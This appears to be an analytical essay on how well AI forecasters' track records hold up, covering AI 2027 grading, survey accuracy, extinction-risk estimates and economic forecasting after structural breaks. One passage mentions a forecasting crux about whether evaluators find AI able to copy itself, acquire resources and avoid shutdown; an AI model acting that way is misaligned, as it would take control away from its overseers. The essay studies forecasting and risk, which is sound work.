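Kokotajlo still thinks the techniques in the essay are technically possible, so he was probably wrong about what people would choose to do with them. But the size of his error is uncertain because people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results. He told Collier that the effect of AI propaganda could be negligible or as large as he had predicted. Nardo quotes Kokotajlo's admission that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion but leaves out the rest of the sentence, in which he calls the matter uncertain.

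Collier remarks that even people who were sceptical about AI worried about misinformation in 2021. So Kokotajlo's mistake about propaganda was a common one, whereas on chatbots and agents he was ahead of almost everyone. This supports the part of Nardo's argument about "alpha", because Kokotajlo had no edge over other forecasters on propaganda.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded it

Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is easier to grade than the earlier essay because it contains more numbers. For each measurable prediction, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimates the pace of actual progress as a multiple of the scenario's pace, so 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion, compared with about two in the scenario, so the multiplier was roughly a third.

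The multiplier can also turn the scenario's dates into new forecasts. If progress runs at p times the scenario's pace, an event the scenario places t years after its publication in April 2025 should happen after t/p years. The scenario has AI taking over coding at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 2.33 years and happen in mid-2027.

To get its February 2026 figure of about 65%, the group averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging all 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. The direct average is higher because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group preferred the lower figure because it considers computing power less central to the pace of AI progress.

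In July, AI Futures Project added a preliminary update that raised the estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave the range of 70% to 90% that Todd cites. These figures don't prove that events caught up with the scenario, because by then the authors had also removed some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power.

A multiplier works for quantities that grow, but it makes little sense for a yes-or-no government decision. The scenario predicted that China would merge the work of its AI laboratories and concentrate its computing power by mid-2026. In August the AI Futures Project called that part of the scenario more of a miss, while noting that its authors are not experts on China. Nardo observes that in December DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing independently.

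This forecast may be wrong only about timing. The scenario predicted the merger for mid-2026, 1.25 years after it was published. At 75% of the predicted pace, the merger would be due around the end of November 2026, and at 65%, in about March 2027. Even so, the technical claim in the same part of the scenario was more accurate. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the authors later estimated the gap at about seven months.

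The authors say their biggest error was in predicting public salience, meaning how prominent AI is in people's minds. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They say AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier, and wonder whether they picked the wrong survey.

Nardo also complains that the group treats the political response as outside its model. Since August, the group's explicit policy has been to assume in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Such forecasts are useful to someone deciding whether a slowdown is needed, but nobody will be able to score them if governments do intervene.

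According to Nardo, politics has also made forecasts vaguer. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a single detailed story about the next five years, alone and over a weekend. *AI 2027* took a team months and covers only about two years, yet it gives wide ranges of dates and separate outcomes depending on whether laboratories coordinate their pace. Kokotajlo's comments to Collier suggest a different explanation. *AI 2027* covers more technological changes than the 2021 story, including AI that rapidly improves itself, and that would make it harder to be precise even if politics did not change.

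### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest's survey for 2025 offers a better test, because the same people forecast both capabilities and effects. Epoch AI reports that the survey had 421 participants, most recruited through X and the AI Digest's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Few groups would have been readier to take rapid growth in AI capabilities seriously, since half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

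The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025. Some participants also gave 80% intervals, ranges that should contain the true answer four times in five. The last column shows how many of those intervals contained it.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
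| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

(Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3%, and may have calculated the last figure in that row before doing so.)

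The medians were close on most benchmarks, but about half the true figure on revenue and three times too high on public concern. This looks like strong support for Nardo. The forecasters erred in opposite directions on the two social questions, so a general tendency to exaggerate or play down AI's importance can't explain both errors.

But the contrast depends partly on the scale. Benchmark scores can't go above 100%, so errors near the top look small. If we convert percentages to odds, the Cybench score of 82% becomes 4.6 to 1 and the forecast of 62% becomes 1.6 to 1. The forecast was therefore off by a factor of 2.8, compared with 1.9 for revenue. The forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified and OSWorld were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.8, close to the revenue error. On this scale, the forecasters still did best on two technical questions, RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

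The interval results also weaken the contrast. Revenue had the worst result, but the intervals for public concern contained the outcome slightly more often than those for Cybench and almost as often as those for FrontierMath. The excellent FrontierMath median also involved some luck. Before OpenAI announced its o3 model, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score, and after the announcement it was about 10% too high.

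Nearly half of the forecasters' error on revenue, in proportional terms, came from old data. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but its number for OpenAI dated from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year, 1.36 times the survey's figure. The forecasters expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the survey's figure, and it grew about 4.8-fold from the corrected one, or 1.4 times as much. Multiplying 1.36 by 1.4 gives the full error, a factor of 1.9.

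The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where many doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so these probabilities earn an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Questions about what institutions will do can also become impossible to score, as a fourth question, on persuasion, did when OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

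Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasters with short and long timelines. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored −0.014 on average, and the others scored +0.059 (higher is better). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time. But the comparison covers only five benchmarks, so it can't show whether either group was better at predicting social effects. Epoch AI also points out that people can agree about future benchmark scores but have different timelines because they disagree about how much the benchmarks mean.

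### Record revenue and ten-minute tasks

Revenue forecasts for 2026 were too low as well. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed that by July. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

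These results fit Todd's view that nearly everyone underestimated AI. They also suggest that capability forecasting carries over fairly well to one economic effect, revenue. The AI Futures Project estimates that revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about a year's progress at the current rate. The group warns that revenue also depends on other things, such as how much computing power companies use to serve customers. Still, a forecaster could have extended this trend with the same logarithmic graph used for capabilities. Many of the survey's participants did extend a trend, but they expected revenue only to double or triple each year.

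Forecasts of wider economic effects did better. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives almost the opposite account, arguing that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam supports this with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. Extrapolating METR's time horizon to 1 September 2026 gives 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI and 177 times that at Google, which implies tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares estimates for the same models. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, they are above 110.

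Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks with answers a computer can check, while real work is messier. But part of the gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR's measured figure in May was 3.1 hours. Naam also acknowledges the objection that some tasks in the company data may be impossible. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, AI must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short ones. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80%.

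Naam and Todd disagree about whether AI was overestimated, largely because they measure different things, and both can be right. A system that handles ten-minute tasks can earn a lot of money if millions of people use it all day, so high revenue is weak evidence that it can work alone for a week.

Naam and Ryan Greenblatt disagree more substantially. In Redwood Research's post on easily checked software tasks, Greenblatt estimates that time horizons on randomly chosen work inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap is not growing quickly. Naam finds a much larger gap that widens every month. The choice of models and the extrapolation may explain some of the difference, but the two also disagree about how well benchmark results carry over to ordinary work. If Naam is right, forecasts based on benchmarks go wrong at the step from passing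 tests to doing a job, well before they reach political effects.

The choice of measure has also changed the grade for *AI 2027*. The blog Second Thoughts objected to the 65% figure because it mostly reflected measures like benchmark scores and data centres, while AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Nine months after that grading, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of this was less than 4%. Some of the change was probably real, but the new figure is based on METR's partly redacted study of Anthropic.

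### How far the evidence supports Nardo

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has a longer record that supports Nardo's argument less than the scenarios do. It has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018. If partial successes count as half, those made up to 2024 scored 75% on industry, 67% on policy, 63% on research, 44% on hardware and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. The low score on geopolitics fits the argument, but it is based on only four predictions.

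We can get larger groups by combining policy with geopolitics and research with hardware, and adding the latest grades from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). The political predictions then score 54% and the technical ones 58%. There are only 14 political predictions, so changing one miss to a success would reverse the order. The predictions also differ in difficulty. One political success predicted that global AI governance would not get far beyond voluntary commitments, which is safer than predicting a particular event.

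The report says that its misses were usually about timing rather than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

None of this evidence directly tests Nardo's claim about "alpha", because forecasters can make larger errors about politics than about technology and still do better than everyone else on both. To test the claim, we would need to check whether the people who did best on capabilities also did better than others on political questions. The AI Digest's data could allow a small test of this kind, since the same people forecast benchmarks, revenue and public concern.

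For now, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Nardo's. Good capability forecasters predicted economic effects that grow with AI's abilities reasonably well, although they underestimated revenue growth. They predicted the reactions of governments and the public badly, but there are only about three separate examples of this: AI's influence on political opinion, China's centralisation of its laboratories, and public concern about AI.

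In all three, the forecasters expected society to react more strongly or sooner than it did. This may be a consistent bias rather than a general inability to forecast politics. A consistent bias is easier to correct, because forecasters could expect slower reactions next time. But if the political awakening that Nardo dates to mid-2026 is real, they would be making that correction just as reactions were speeding up.

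## Does short-run accuracy tell us whose estimate of catastrophe to believe?

So far, short-run accuracy gives us very little basis for choosing between estimates of catastrophe. Forecasters with similar short-run records disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe by a factor of ten or more, and there is no outcome to check their estimates against. Researchers have tried several indirect ways of judging the estimates, with limited success.

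### How far apart the estimates are

The XPT included questions about catastrophe, which would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, which would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar gives the median estimates for disasters caused by AI.

| Disaster and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
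| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but these experts may not be typical of their fields. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks unusually seriously. About half the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

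The superforecasters expected AI to improve too slowly, but most of their disagreement with the experts about extinction risk is about what powerful AI would do once it existed. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores has little bearing on that. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI, here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered.) Even on this shared assumption, the experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters', down from nine.

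*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to give estimates above 10%. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

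After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the growing political response to AI. The remaining gap of more than 150-fold shows that a long discussion may not bring informed people together, but it doesn't measure how much they usually differ, because the organisers chose participants who disagreed.

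Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing on a scale of centuries, which no existing forecasting record covers.

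### Do more accurate forecasters give lower estimates?

The XPT allows a direct test because the same people forecast near-term events and distant risks. Once 38 near-term questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

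We can't dismiss either the people who fear AI or the people who don't as bad forecasters. Several people in the concerned group of 2023 had strong public records on short-run questions. Accurate forecasters outside the XPT also disagree with its superforecasters. Metaculus did better than either XPT group in Steinhardt's ranking of AI forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that Metaculus's estimate of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. However, Metaculus is popular with people who already worry about such risks.

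But the test was not very sensitive. The participant groups had similar scores, and 38 questions, many of them related, leave a lot of room for luck. Luck in the scores weakens any correlation with them, multiplying it by √R, where R is the scores' reliability. Suppose the 38 questions carried as much information as ten independent ones. With the values of k estimated from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, R would be 0.30 to 0.41, and a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would show up as 0.11 to 0.13. Among 169 people, chance often produces correlations of up to about 0.15, so the test could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.2.

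Skill could help forecasters estimate the risk even if its true correlation with their estimates were zero. Suppose the right estimate is 2%, skilled forecasters say anything from 1% to 4%, and unskilled ones say anything from 0.1% to 40%. If each group is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor, skill has no correlation with how high the estimates are, yet the skilled forecasters are much closer to the truth. The XPT's result shows that accurate forecasters don't share one view of the risk. We would need to know the right answer to learn whether they are better at judging it.

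The result also covers accuracy on every subject, including hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. On the four AI outcomes discussed earlier, the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters and also more worried about extinction. This is a reason to take the higher estimates more seriously, but only a slight one, because the four outcomes were closely related and someone can be right about how fast AI improves but wrong about whether it will kill people.

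Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only at long range. The researchers suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of an embarrassing score. That is plausible, and it fits the finding that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. But the worried participants would also have made extreme forecasts only at long range if they believed that the danger begins with systems far more capable than those of 2024.

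### What quiet years can show

Suppose one person gives extinction a 1% chance over the next century and another gives it 10%, and that the chance is the same in every year humanity reaches (a constant hazard). The chance of surviving the first five years is then 0.99^0.05, or 99.95%, by the lower estimate and 0.90^0.05, or 99.47%, by the higher one. The ratio of these two chances, the likelihood ratio, is 1.005. If we initially found both people equally credible, five years without extinction would raise our confidence in the lower estimate from 50% to 50.1%. Surviving the whole century would raise it only to 52.4%.

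Few people who fear AI think the yearly risk is constant. If they expect most of the danger after 2040, years without a catastrophe before then are even less informative. Someone who puts a 10% risk on the next five years alone makes a more testable forecast, but five years without a catastrophe would still favour a rival who said 0.1% by only 1.11 to 1.

An extinction would be much stronger evidence, favouring the person who said 10% by ten to one, but nobody would be left to use it. This also undermines the incentive to be honest because, as Astral Codex Ten notes, nobody can be paid or congratulated after humanity dies out. In every future where a forecaster receives a Brier score, the outcome is 0 and the penalty for forecasting p is p². A person who cares only about the score should therefore say 0%, whatever they believe. The problem is smaller for a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity,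 since most forecasters would survive. The XPT's organisers avoided this incentive problem by paying for other things, such as persuasive arguments and accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

### Near-term questions that would change minds

Another approach is to ask people now which events of the next few years would change their estimates. In the 2023 project, participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions about such events, called cruxes. For the most promising cruxes, each person estimated the chance of the event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened.

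For example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might give an event a 20% chance, and say that their estimate of catastrophe would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must equal 25%. A question is informative if people expect the answer to change their estimates a lot.

The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped for a larger reduction, but notes that people who disagree this much are unlikely to have a single question that would settle their disagreement, because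 if they did, they would already disagree less.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes a way to write better questions by interviewing experts about which events would matter most. The resulting questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms, though only eight superforecasters judged them.

All these figures depend on people predicting their own reactions, and those predictions may be wrong. The answer to a question can also change people's opinions without being good evidence about the risk. For example, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would become more or less worried. Updating on peers' views is reasonable if the peers have learned something new, but it can also lead a whole group to make the same mistake.

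In the project, progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. This is discouraging for anyone relying on track records, because forecasters have been scored most often on these subjects. The concerned group cared more about research on making AI safe, and the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, but few people have a track record on any of these.

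### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

To separate the pace of AI from its danger, a LEAP survey that closed in June 2026 asked for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers.

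| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose the two futures in these answers are the only ones possible. Someone who gives the rapid one a 20% chance should put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 3.6%, and someone who gives it 60% should put the risk at 6.8%. A good record of forecasting AI's capabilities can help us choose between 20% and 60%, but it can't help us judge whether 10% is the right figure for the rapid future.

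By the end of 2030 we should know roughly which future we are in. We will never be able to score the forecasts for the other future, and we will have to wait until 2050 or 2100 to score the longer-range forecasts for the one we are in.

It is also hard to say how much of the fivefold difference by 2100 comes from speed itself. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, illustrate this problem with a pandemic example. Governments are most likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still expect more deaths if masks are required. Similarly, rapid AI progress may be more likely if governments have failed to regulate AI, and that failure could itself be dangerous.

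The June survey also asked about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Forecasts of such an event might be scored much sooner. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance by 2050, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. Both superforecasters and experts thought that the event, if it happens at all, is as likely as not to happen by 2035. Superforecasters gave this disaster a higher probability than experts did, whereas in the XPT they gave extinction a lower one. The group that proves more accurate about large accidents may therefore not be more accurate about extinction.

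### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring lets organisers score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. They recruit people with good track records, divide them into two groups, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If you expect the other group to research a question carefully and answer honestly, the best way to predict their median is to do the same.

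When a prize depends on agreement, forecasters can settle on an answer that took little or no work. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They might all say zero without doing any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If two of them give the same answer, the third gains nothing by giving a different one. To solve this, the paper assumes that at least one person always works hard and that the others know it.

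The paper also has a formal model in which a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize for matching the others with weight π. With squared penalties for missing either, the best answer is

f = (α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π).

If you expect the others to be right on average, the two estimates are the same and your best answer is an honest one. But if you expect them to be too low by b, your best answer is πb/(α + π) below your honest estimate. Raising the prize encourages effort, and in the second case it also encourages conformity.

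An experiment in June 2021 tested reciprocal scoring, which judges forecasters by how close they come to a panel of superforecasters. The 1,284 participants, recruited online, forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly told them that they would be judged by Brier scores, by reciprocal scoring, or not at all. The median error was 0.53 standard deviations below the control group's average with Brier scoring, 0.52 below it with reciprocal scoring, and 0.34 below it in the control group itself. On a measure that used people's whole range of forecasts, Brier scoring did slightly better. So reciprocal scoring works about as well as ordinary scoring for questions less than a month ahead, on which people can look up plenty of facts.

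In the XPT, people who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar reports a median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 of 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, only five people. This favours the lower estimates if reciprocal scores measure judgment about events up to 80 years away, but it is unclear whether they do.

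Reciprocal scores, which measure how well forecasters predict one another's answers, may reflect familiarity with other superforecasters. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers, but superforecasters scored higher overall because they predicted one another better. They are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which lowers a reciprocal score but is a mistake about other people's views, not about AI.

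### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should set these estimates aside. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to AI causing human extinction. No one has seen a very large asteroid strike Earth, but scientists can estimate the risk from physics and the frequency of thousands of small impacts. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and politics. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and the only reason to trust that judgment is their track record.

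Narayanan and Kapoor also think a good track record doesn't tell us whether to believe a forecaster's estimate of AI extinction. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it, because the two subjects are so different. They think AI extinction is just as different from everything that forecasters have been scored on.

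The estimates also vary widely within each group. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk ran from 0.25% to 12%. A question's wording can matter even more. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the tournament's organisers asked them for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who think about probabilities more often.

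Narayanan and Kapoor add that we can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never says less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that to be 95% sure the better forecaster comes out ahead, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

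Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true chance below 1%, and about 100,000 questions are enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern such rare events, so a tournament devoted to them could in principle detect the exaggeration. But no forecaster of AI risk has a record like that, and such a record would still consist of ordinary rare events.

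Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI is very powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. If we must trust one group, they prefer superforecasters to AI experts, because past research found that subject experts forecast worse. The XPT's near-term results weaken that argument.

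One reader replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know this. Their essay does argue for treating the two sides differently, because those who want to restrict people's freedom should have to justify it. That is a principle about government, and someone could accept it without thinking the risk is low.

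Another reply is that governments have to rely on some estimate. Doing nothing makes sense only if the danger is small enough, and "small" might mean one in a hundred to one official and one in a million to another. Stating a probability at least lets others see the disagreement and notice when someone's view changes. This is a good reason to publish the numbers, but it doesn't make them accurate.

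The two sides agree about more than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well is likely to predict later ones well, and Narayanan is a co-author of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. But they don't think a good record on milestones shows that someone's forecasts of extinction are reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends scoring forecasters on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, but calls extending such methods to long-range questions an open problem.

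Some decisions don't require us to choose between the estimates. XPT participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different disasters. Both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI, despite the wide gap in their estimates of extinction risk. Whom to believe matters more for drastic measures, such as halting AI development, which might be justified at a risk of 3% but not at 0.38%.

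## What happened to economic forecasters when the economy changed?

Economic forecasters have been through many changes of regime, while AI forecasters have been through only one or two, too few to show whether those who were accurate before a change stay accurate after it. One survey of American professional forecasters began in 1968 and continued through the high inflation of the 1970s, a long calm from the mid-1980s and the financial crisis of 2008. Researchers can compare its forecasts, and those of similar surveys elsewhere, with what happened before and after each change. Forecasters missed most of the large changes. Some were probably more skilful than others, but those who did well in calm years did not always do well in turbulent ones.

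### Why forecasts fail at a break

Clements and Hendry (2006), in *Forecasting with Breaks*, treat a structural break as a permanent change in a model's parameters, the numbers that describe how one thing depends on others. In their account, a location shift, which is a change in the average level of the thing being forecast, damages forecasts most. A change in how strongly that thing responds to its causes usually does much less harm.

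Suppose average growth has been 2% a year, and a model predicts it from a survey of business confidence:

growth = 2 + 0.5 × (confidence − its average).

The model is accurate until a break. The table follows it for four years under two possible breaks. In one, average growth falls to 0.5% but confidence has the same effect as before. In the other, average growth stays at 2% but confidence no longer has any effect.

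| Year | Confidence, relative to its average | Forecast | Growth if the average falls | Growth if confidence stops mattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2 | −2 | 1.0% | −0.5% | 2.0% |
| 3 | +1 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | −1 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Sum | | 8.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

The model's forecasts are 1.5 points too high every year when the average falls, even though confidence still has the effect the model assumes. When confidence stops mattering, the only cause in the model is useless, yet no error exceeds one point and the errors cancel out over the four years.

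The same reasoning explains why crude models often forecast well enough in stable times. Leaving out a cause whose average effect is constant makes a model's forecasts noisier, but not too high or too low on average. A model that described the economy perfectly before a location shift will fail after it as badly as a crude one. Many economic models are also built to forecast a return to the economy's usual level after a disturbance, so after a location shift they keep forecasting a return to a level that no longer exists.

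A forecaster can adapt by adding last year's error to this year's forecast, which economists call an intercept correction. In the example, this removes the whole error from the second year on. The drawback is that last year's error was partly luck. If luck alone gives errors a variance of s², and the average shifts by d, the mean squared error is

s² + d² without the correction, and 2s² with it.

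The correction therefore helps if d is larger than s. With s = 1 and d = 1.5, it lowers the mean squared error from 3.25 to 2. If there has been no shift, the correction raises the error from 1 to 2. A forecaster who routinely makes it will therefore have a worse record than the others in a stable period, even though that habit would help most after a break.

### The recessions forecasters missed

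An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined forecasts of annual growth in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted any year when a country's economy shrank as a recession, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 cases. The forecasts came from Consensus Economics, a firm that averages the predictions of private economists. The table shows how often the average forecast was below zero, and how far it exceeded actual growth in recession years.

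| Forecast made in | Recessions predicted (of 153) | False alarms | Average error in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points too high |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points too high |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points too high |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points too high |

Forecasters missed 35 recessions even in their October forecasts for the same year. The consensus forecast in April of the year before was right in 1,150 cases, while never predicting a recession would have been right in 1,153. So an economist could have had a good record on this question without knowing anything about recessions.

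The count is a little unfair to the forecasters. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of a recession may still give 1% growth as their best single guess, and that guess counts as a miss in the table. Looking only at recession years also makes any forecaster seem too optimistic, which is the bias Tichy described.

A fairer test is whether one revision helps to predict the next across all years. An and colleagues found that it did. When the consensus growth forecast fell by one point between October and the following April, it typically fell by another 0.35 points by the next October. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts typically fell by another 0.21 points. Forecasters were too slow to act on what they already knew, much like the superforecasters and experts who have kept raising their estimates of AI's impact.

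Forecasters also missed booms. Their forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low in December of a boom year. This counts against the idea that economists just dislike giving bad news, and it fits the tendency of their models to return to the average. Economists may also risk less damage to their reputations by missing a recession along with everyone else than by predicting one that doesn't come. The IMF's inside knowledge doesn't seem to have helped much. In forecasts made in April of the year before, the IMF missed 147 of the 153 recessions and private economists missed 148.

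The financial crisis of 2008 is the best-known case. Ahir and Loungani report in a VoxEU article that consensus forecasts had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by September of the year before. In January 2008, forecasters expected the American economy to grow by about 3% in 2009, but it shrank by nearly 3%.

Forecasters were more willing to predict recessions afterwards, with mixed results. In September 2009 they predicted that eight countries would be in recession in 2010, and three were. They again largely failed to predict the recessions of 2011 and 2012. The data from An and colleagues show signs of a small improvement, with the April forecasts predicting none of the 70 recessions before 2008 and five of the 83 from 2008 on. But some of the later recessions were easier to predict. Greece, for example, was in recession every year from 2008 to 2013, so a forecaster who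 predicted each year that the recession would continue would have been right five times.

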